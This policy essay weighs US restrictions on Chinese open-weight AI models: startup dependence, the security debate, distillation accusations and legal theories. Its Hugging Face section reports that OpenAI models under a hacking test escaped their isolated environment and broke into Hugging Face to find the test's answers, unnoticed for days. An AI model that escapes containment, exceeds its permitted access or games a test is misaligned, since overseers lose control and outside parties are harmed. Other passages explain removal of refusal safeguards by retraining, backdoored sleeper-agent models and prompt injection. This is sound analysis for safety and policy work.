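Many companies that use Chinese models don't get this control. Relative to its size, DeepSeek was the fastest-growing software vendor in Ramp's June ranking because American companies were paying it directly and sending data through its platform. The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* (2026) reported that Kharazian warned of security and competitive risks from this direct use and doubted that the trend would last. Companies that use an American host keep their data in the country but rely on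 the host.

Companies can also avoid dependence on one supplier by using several. Okta (2026), which manages employees' access to software, found that the share of companies using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June. Having two closed suppliers gives a customer some bargaining power, though either can still withdraw a model. Switching away from an open-weight model also takes work. eWeek noted that startups had spent months writing code and prompts around particular Chinese models, and that replacing one was an engineering project.

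A downloaded model also comes with little support. When Kummer first ran K3, he left out a setting, so the model didn't reason before it answered. It scored 42% on the warning-sign test instead of 61%, and the software gave no warning. A closed supplier would normally handle such details. Customers can pay a host to do so, but TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) listed unclear vendor accountability among the drawbacks of using Chinese models.

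Future versions are a more serious problem, because a developer that publishes one model has no duty to publish the next or to release it under the same licence. A company can keep using its old copy, unlike a closed model that the developer has retired, but the copy will gradually fall behind newer models.

### Dependence on China

This matters more when the developers are Chinese. Chinese laboratories released the top open model, by both size and ability, in nearly every month of 2026 up to August, according to Hugging Face figures that Nolan cited. "The open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built," Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian told Fortune (2026). Companies that adopt open models to avoid relying on a single supplier, as the letter promises they can, could therefore end up relying on a single country. Reuters reported in November that China hawks feared Beijing was using cheap models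 to "hook" American companies.

Dependence on Chinese models is only partly like other kinds of dependence. If China stopped exporting a raw material, American factories would eventually run out, but a downloaded model would keep working. China could withhold later versions, but American developers can learn from the ones they have. According to Huxiu, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the American company Thinking Machines had used a Kimi model to help train its own open model, Inkling. Still, a company that has built its products around Kimi would notice the loss of updates within months, because models improve so fast.

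Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wanted to ban federal contractors from using Chinese models and to support an open American alternative. He argued that a contractor ban would send "an unmistakable demand signal" for American models. A contractor ban is a better answer to dependence on Chinese models than a general ban, since it would create customers for American developers without taking Chinese models away from every startup. Neither ban would stop companies in other countries from adopting them. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* added that restrictions would make Chinese models harder for Americans to examine.

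The dependence objection is therefore mainly a reason to build good American open models. In December, Raschka estimated that Chinese open models were about three months ahead of American ones. Until the American models catch up, a ban would guarantee a loss of access that is otherwise only a future possibility.

### Would hundreds of startups "instantly die"?

Suhail Doshi's warning was a prediction by a founder lobbying against a ban, and he gave no count of the companies at risk. Huxiu links it to a claim that nearly half of surveyed startups ran their products directly on Chinese open-weight models, but gives no sample size or method. If those surveyed were the 179 signatories of the startups' letter, half would be about 90 companies. Doshi's "hundreds" would then be right only if many more companies outside that group were at risk, and if companies using Chinese models could not survive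 without them.

Lindy's experience suggests that a ban could do serious damage. If the company had to return to Anthropic at the old prices, its bill for models would again be its largest expense and exceed its payroll. A startup with thin margins and little cash might not survive that for long. But Lindy had paid those prices until June, and American prices had fallen by August. It could also have tried a cheaper closed model, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, or an American open model.

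Most of the businesses in Ramp's data that used model-serving platforms already paid an American developer, so they could have moved some work there quickly. Companies with high volumes, low prices and products tuned to one model's weights would be the worst affected. Even Harvey, which trained its legal model from K3, had previously built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

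The startups' letter contains a more defensible version of the warning. Its signatories called a ban an "intelligence tax" that would raise costs, narrow choice and entrench the largest suppliers. Available prices support the claim that costs would rise for companies that do a lot of routine work. Startups that could not pass the higher costs on to their customers would be hurt most.

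## The security argument: defenders, attackers and irreversible release

Nvidia and its co-signers argue that restricting open-weight models would make the country less safe. If restrictions made it safer, they might be worth the higher bills for startups. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the disagreement as whether safety comes from "spreading powerful AI or containing it". The answer may be different for hacking than for biology.

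### The case for openness

Nvidia and its co-signers argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. A defender who relies on a closed model can use it only as its developer allows, while criminals ignore usage policies.

The signatories also argue that many outside teams can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier.

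The comparison with software works less well for repairs, because nobody can find and correct a fault by reading K3's 2.8 trillion numbers, as a programmer can with source code. If the fault is a weak safeguard, a criminal will also keep the old version after a fix is released.

Finally, the signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If much of the economy depends on a few of them, a single failure has widespread effects. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June is an example, although a government order caused it, not a technical fault. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related argument that restricting access may undermine safety, but acknowledges that users can remove a model's guardrails with very little computing power.

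### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Opponents begin with the letter's concession that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

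The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic found the conversations on its own service and blocked them. If the scientists had run a downloaded model, its developer would have had no conversations to find. However, Gounder stressed that Anthropic had acted voluntarily. Closed weights make monitoring possible but don't guarantee it.

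The letter says little about the removal of safeguards. Nvidia was franker three days later when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Axios quoted the company as acknowledging "attempts to weaken safeguards or repurpose capabilities for cyber attacks". Nvidia added, correctly, that such risks were not unique to open systems, but they are harder to manage in open ones. A user who controls the machine can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model. Refusals that the developer trained into the model itself are only slightly more durable, and Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove them.

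The same researchers report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and this is such a harm, though it involves image generators rather than language models such as K3.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attack on Hugging Face gave both sides a test case. On 16 July, the day Moonshot launched K3, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and did not yet know which model was responsible.

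On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which it had been running through an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off its usual filters. It ran the test in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), no employee had told them to do this, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days.

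Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. The company had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models through their commercial APIs, but the analysis meant sending large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Perrigo attributes such refusals partly to White House anxiety about giving foreign adversaries powerful hacking tools.

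Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, so none of the attacker's data or the exposed credentials left its systems. With the model's help, its staff reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, and the company estimated that it would usually take days. The company said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion after its monitoring had already flagged it, although Perrigo wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only because of a Chinese model.

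Supporters of open models quickly cited the case. Nvidia said that defenders who could not run advanced AI themselves were constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most". Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety.

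People worried about open models cited the same event. Axios called it a "live test" of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that open-weight models become harder to control as they become more capable. Perrigo reported that many people expected worse attacks once open models caught up with the models that had broken into Hugging Face. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, mentioned the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, their bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. A developer cannot throttle copies that other people have downloaded.

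### What one break-in can show

The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model can work in its place. But one case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

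The case also doesn't fit the letter's demand for "comparable capabilities" well. GLM-5.2 was well behind the leading American models in government hacking tests, and one of the intruding models was stronger than any on sale, yet GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs. Some defensive work evidently doesn't need a model as strong as the attacker's. This is a better reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available than to publish the most capable hacking models. Defenders probably do need a comparable model to search their own software for unknown security holes, since a weaker one may miss what the attacker's model finds.

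Closed developers can also give approved defenders special access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity after the break-in and encouraged other defenders to apply. Earlier membership might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside company, possibly the one whose models had attacked it. Many organisations will also not think to apply until they are under attack. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Doing so is much easier for a company with its own servers and AI engineers than for a small hospital.

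The incident is weak evidence against open weights because the attacking models were closed. OpenAI held the weights and still lost control of the models for days. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios. These events support the signatories' warning that closed models are not safe by default.

Afterwards, though, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, which it could do because it controlled the weights. If the weights had been online, people could have kept running the model anyway.

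The incident revealed less about what models can do. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) wrote that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The new evidence was that they had done it on a real company's network.

### Cyberattacks and biology

The letter's security argument covers cyberattacks but not biology. Amodei raised biology in Anthropic's 27 July statement. He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its "assertions" that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His description slightly overstates the letter's claims, since the signatories say only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they say without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability".

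Amodei objects that attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from the same model. In software they often do, because a model that finds a security hole for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can sometimes fix it within hours. But he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A model might help design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate the population, so the same model would save the attacker far more time.

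He presented this as a worry and wanted testing before release to settle it. His argument shows that the letter's reasoning about cyberattacks doesn't automatically extend to other dangers, but not that K3 could help make such a weapon. The joint British and American test of K3 covered only hacking. The contrast with software is also less sharp than it looks, because many organisations take months to install a patch.

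Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August blog post whose author was neutral on open weights, argues in reply that society would get a warning before a catastrophe. Most bioterrorists have been inept, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, the author expects it to make them twice as effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything".

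The blogger also gives the best counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack in the short period between a small increase in danger and a huge one. He acknowledges this risk but expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would get the government's attention.

Irreversibility is also a problem for his reply, because a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave every earlier model in circulation. The plan works only if the models people have already downloaded by then can't be used for much worse attacks. New open-weight models arrive every month or two, so that depends on how large each improvement is and how quickly anyone notices that AI helped with an attack.

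Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, replied to Amodei on 30 July. It found his concerns about cybersecurity credible but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. It also noted that authorised security testers use open models. The point about sophisticated actors is convincing for governments and well-funded criminal groups, which can train or steal models, but less so for a lone terrorist, who may depend on whatever is free to download.

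Amodei's concern does little to support the measures the White House was considering. He wrote that banning American businesses from using these models would not address the danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A rule about what developers may release would address it more directly, but the US government has no direct authority over a release in Beijing.

### The added risk of one more model

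Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI applied a test similar to NTIA's standard of marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. They retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with what was already available.

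The retrained model almost never refused dangerous requests. It was generally the most capable open-weight model on the biology tests, but only slightly. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It performed below OpenAI's closed o3 model on most of the company's own biology tests and fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible.

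OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But it had not retrained the competing open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. The test was also much more demanding than the usual check of whether the released version refuses harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers still rarely test open models after malicious retraining, and that researchers don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

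Even with good testing, comparing each new model only with the best one already online can make every release look like a small step while the total danger keeps growing. Between June and November 2026, Chinese developers went from GLM-5.2 to K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's hacking tests. Regulators would therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the previous release.

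### Do safeguards survive release?

The opponents' case would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove. So far, safeguards that teach a model to refuse have done badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had specially hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one attack removed most of the refusals while largely preserving the model's abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but larger models are not obviously better protected.

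Some defences perform better in their developers' tests than in tests by outside teams. Hossain and colleagues note that developers often report defences withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. When outside teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studied six defences that worked against the attacks their designers had tried, and found that they weakened as training continued. The attacker decides how long to continue, and few realistic attackers could make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

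People who want a modified model can download one that somebody else has already changed. In a pilot benchmark published in July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on such versions. The center also complained that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what models can do, while developers mostly test safety privately against their own standards.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on potentially dangerous biology from the training data before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the relevant material, more than ten times as much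 as earlier methods.

This is the most encouraging result for publishing weights safely, but it has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example from a web search, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood their strongest combined attack. Their attacks also used only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so an attacker with more money could use far more.

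Filtering has not always worked, either. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological ability. One possible reason is that the remaining biology data was still plenty to learn from.

Newer methods collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the model so that the developer can delete that part. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and that Amodei cited as promising for open weights. Deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore through further training. But the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, while K3 has about 560 times as many, and the researchers measured text prediction rather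 than performance on real tasks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, the design that K3 uses, by moving hazardous knowledge into extra experts that the developer removes before release.

All these methods suit biology better than hacking. A model can be useful to most businesses without knowing much about dangerous viruses. But attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge about software, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive knowledge as an unsolved problem. The most promising safeguard, removing a model's knowledge of how attacks work, might also make it useless for the kind of investigation that Hugging Face carried out. The signatories emphasise this defensive use more than any other benefit.

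The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models a key evidence gap. Developers have begun to use some of these safeguards, but nobody yet knows how well they withstand determined attackers outside the laboratory.

### Hidden flaws and backdoors in Chinese models

Besides the misuse of models, US officials worried that Chinese models might harm companies that use them for legitimate purposes. This worry covers several problems that need different remedies.

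Some of the problems are ordinary weaknesses that testers have measured. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI found Chinese models unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. One DeepSeek model also complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A company that hosts such a model can add filters and limit what it can access, but this takes work and does not remove the weakness.

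CAISI also found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, such as denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when they run on American servers. This matters for a search engine or a school, but probably not for a company that uses K3 to lay out web pages.

CrowdStrike, a security company that was among the letter's first signatories, found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The result looks suspicious but doesn't prove sabotage, because training the model to avoid certain subjects could have accidentally damaged its other behaviour. In either case, customers might not notice that they are getting worse code.

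A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that somebody has deliberately trained into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger. None of the findings above shows that a Chinese developer has planted one, but researchers have shown that it is possible. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models behaved helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in other circumstances. The trigger could be as innocent as the current year in the model's instructions. Such a model can pass standard safety tests, so a clean result from CAISI would not completely rule out a backdoor.

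Methods for finding backdoors are still immature. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, so the method's only errors were backdoored responses it missed. The researchers tested it on one model they already knew had a backdoor, whereas someone inspecting K3 would not know whether it had one. They had not yet tested the method on larger models or other kinds of trigger.

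The letter's case for inspection is nevertheless strongest here. With the weights, outside researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor, while customers of a closed service mostly have to trust its developer. But running the model on an American server does not remove flaws already in the weights. A company that uses K3 to write software therefore still has to check the code, especially if some of it may be used in a power station or a defence system.

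## Distillation: ordinary technique or theft

The administration's main public complaint against Moonshot was about how it trained K3. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and two days later Nvidia and its co-signers defended distillation in their letter. Distillation covers several practices that differ in what the copier needs and how much it learns.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

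A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In the classic form the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose both models have to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only three words are possible:

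| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability before training |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.10 |

If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, added up over all the words:

L₁ = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

L₁ is 0.23 in this example (with natural logarithms) and falls to zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The student can learn from this single set of teacher probabilities that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

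A developer can do this with its own models, but the AI software company MindStudio points out that the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not give customers the full probabilities. A customer normally gets only the written answer. The student can still learn from it by treating it as the correct text. For an answer made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces:

L₂ = − Σ log q( yᵢ | the prompt and the words before yᵢ )

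If the teacher answers "Canberra", L₂ is −log 0.60, or 0.51, and training makes the student more likely to say Canberra. The answer contains no information about Sydney. Averaged over very many answers, L₂ is lowest for the same student as L₁, so both methods train toward the same student. But someone who saw only written answers would have to ask this question about 650 times to estimate the teacher's 7% probability for Sydney with a standard error of one percentage point.

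Distillers ask many different questions because the student improves mainly at the kinds of task that the answers cover. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says such a dataset usually has around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Distillers may collect far more. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* cites an earlier accusation by Anthropic that Alibaba had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions with Claude in six weeks. That is only about 27 a day per account, which would not look unusual for a programmer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding such traffic to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", according to WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*.

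The most valuable text is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, since it shows the student how to work through a problem. Anthropic tested this by training student models on output from Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This is evidence against MindStudio's further claim that training on finished text transfers style and tone but not underlying ability. If only style and tone transferred, the fuller text would not have made the student better at fixing bugs.

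### The accusation of 22 July

Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, which let it switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew. Axios reported that Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer and the State Department official Jacob Helberg made similar claims of theft that week. The administration published no logs, account records or technical comparison of the two models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

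The best published evidence against Moonshot is older and concerns other versions of Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had used hundreds of accounts to collect examples of coding, data analysis and the use of software tools, and had later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

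The claim is specific, but it comes from a competitor that did not publish the underlying data. It fits what users noticed in January, when Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert attributes this habit in Chinese models to training on Claude's text. A model could also pick up the name from conversations posted online, so the slip is suggestive at most.

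According to Just Security, Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and said the model's abilities came from its own innovations. The blogger ignacyr reports in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that Moonshot also said the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a leading model. China's commerce ministry made the same argument in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the American accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

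### Do the dates and test results fit?

The dates weaken the accusation even more than Moonshot suggested. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 of the 37 days. It also had safeguards against distillation from the start, according to an Anthropic document that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June.

At the rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, Moonshot could still have collected about 12 million exchanges in those 18 days. Distillers can also switch quickly to a new model. Anthropic said in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

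Using the text in time would have been harder. Moonshot had to train K3 on a vast quantity of general text before Fable's answers could be of much use. Lambert explains that developers mostly use a teacher's answers in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. A long stretch of further work follows, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher. Kratsios's claim could still be true in a weak sense if Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in training or in a small experiment, but those answers can't explain much of K3's ability. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more, since Moonshot had months to use them.

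The Decoder found support for the accusation in the joint British and American test of K3. The model did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking, and a dataset collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This explanation is plausible but not necessary, because K3's exploit score was not far below those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, American models of similar general ability. Anthropic's later claims also weaken it. The company wrote in October that Zhipu had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models, which means the filters had not kept such material from distillers.

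However, K3 beat Fable 5 on Arena's front-end coding ranking, and Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that the model challenged the idea that Chinese developers were advancing simply by learning from American ones. A model that only copied another should not outperform it, so the ranking shows that Moonshot did substantial work of its own. It does not rule out distillation, because a developer can train a model on another model's answers and then improve it through reinforcement learning.

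### Where Kratsios and the letter differ

Kratsios had raised industrial-scale distillation in his April memo. In July he wrote that "legitimate" distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, had a vital role in open innovation, but he called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" unacceptable. In February, Anthropic had also described distillation as widely used and legitimate, noting that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

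Nvidia and its co-signers place distillation in "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". They too make an exception, for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Nobody in this dispute publicly defended the use of thousands of false accounts. The two positions differ more in less extreme cases:

| Case | Kratsios's post | The letter |
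|---|---|---|
| A developer distils its own large model into a cheaper one | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| A company openly buys answers and trains a rival model, against the seller's terms | Unclear, because nothing is covert | Depends on whether breaking a contract counts as "unlawful" |
| A company collects millions of answers through false accounts | Theft | Probably "unlawful" |
| A startup trains its model on the outputs of a Kimi model it has downloaded | Not addressed | Legitimate |

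Kratsios's test depends on scale, secrecy and purpose, which officials can assess themselves, using unpublished intelligence if necessary. The letter's test is whether somebody broke the law, which a court would normally decide after hearing both sides. The signatories accordingly want narrow legal and commercial rules, whereas Bessent had threatened sanctions, which the government can impose without proving theft in court.

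The startup in the last row is the hardest case for the administration. If K2.5 contains abilities taken from Claude, every American product built on it, including Cursor's, may contain them too. The chairs of two House committees had already started to investigate the "redistribution of those stolen capabilities as open-weight models" and the models' use in products for American developers, CyberScoop reported. David Sacks criticised this reasoning on the All-In podcast in July, saying that treating Chinese models as tainted by unproven theft would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). In January 2025, however, he had said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

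### What law would Moonshot have broken?

"Theft" is a political description, and Anthropic would have to plead a more specific claim in court. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, sorts the possible claims into copyright, breach of contract, and torts and other statutes.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the company does not sell access in China. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Anthropic says Chinese developers often buy access through resellers, so Moonshot could argue that it never accepted the terms. A contract claim against Moonshot also would not cover Cursor or anyone else who downloaded a Kimi model. Even if Anthropic won damages in an American court, they would be hard to collect in Beijing.

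A copyright claim looks weaker because copyright protects original works of human authorship, as Variant notes, and Claude's answers have no human author in the usual sense. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and a distiller who evades Anthropic's filters has arguably done something similar. Anthropic would still have to identify a copyrighted work behind the lock. Its software might qualify, but a distiller never gets a copy of it.

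A trade-secret claim would depend on what Moonshot took. Answers that Anthropic sells to millions of customers are hardly secret. The model's full reasoning is a better candidate because Anthropic tries to hide it. US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which fairly describes studying a product's outputs, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. So the use of false accounts could make otherwise permissible study misappropriation, if Anthropic could show that the material was secret and that Moonshot was behind the accounts.

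The International Trade Commission, where Just Security recommended sending such complaints, may be unable to act on this one because K3 reaches the United States as a download. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the commission's authority covers physical articles and not data sent electronically.

### The charge of inconsistency

American developers trained their own models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking permission. CyberScoop noted that critics and plaintiffs in several ongoing lawsuits accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of building their businesses on other people's work. On 1 September the Justice Department sided with the developers in a brief filed in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted text was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*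 (Klaassen, 2026) contrasts this with Washington's description of Chinese distillation as a "malicious attack" and argues that the government can't consistently hold both positions.

Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, but the strongest complaint against Moonshot concerns false accounts and broken terms of service. A judge made a similar distinction in Anthropic's own case in June 2025, ruling that training on books was fair use but building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. By that reasoning, a company can act unlawfully in getting its training material even if the training itself is lawful.

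Klaassen's charge is much stronger against officials who say Moonshot stole the abilities themselves. If a developer may learn from a novelist's copyrighted prose without paying, it is hard to see why Moonshot should not be allowed to learn from machine-written text that probably has no copyright. The Chinese ministry's version of the charge is weaker, because American startups that trained on Kimi models used weights Moonshot had published under a licence allowing modification, while Anthropic had expressly refused permission.

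### Anthropic's October defences

Brockman told Axios in July that distillation was "definitely a technical issue". Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%.

The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning. 许 describes restrictions on who can reuse it. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, a method distillers had used to extract the reasoning. A two-stage filter also looks for extraction attempts, such as asking Claude to translate its previous reasoning into another language. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests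 it blocks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

Anthropic puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but a legitimate customer whose request it wrongly blocks may still have to pay. The defences also required some developers to update their software. Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and acknowledged that model developers have a financial incentive not to act because distillers are paying customers.

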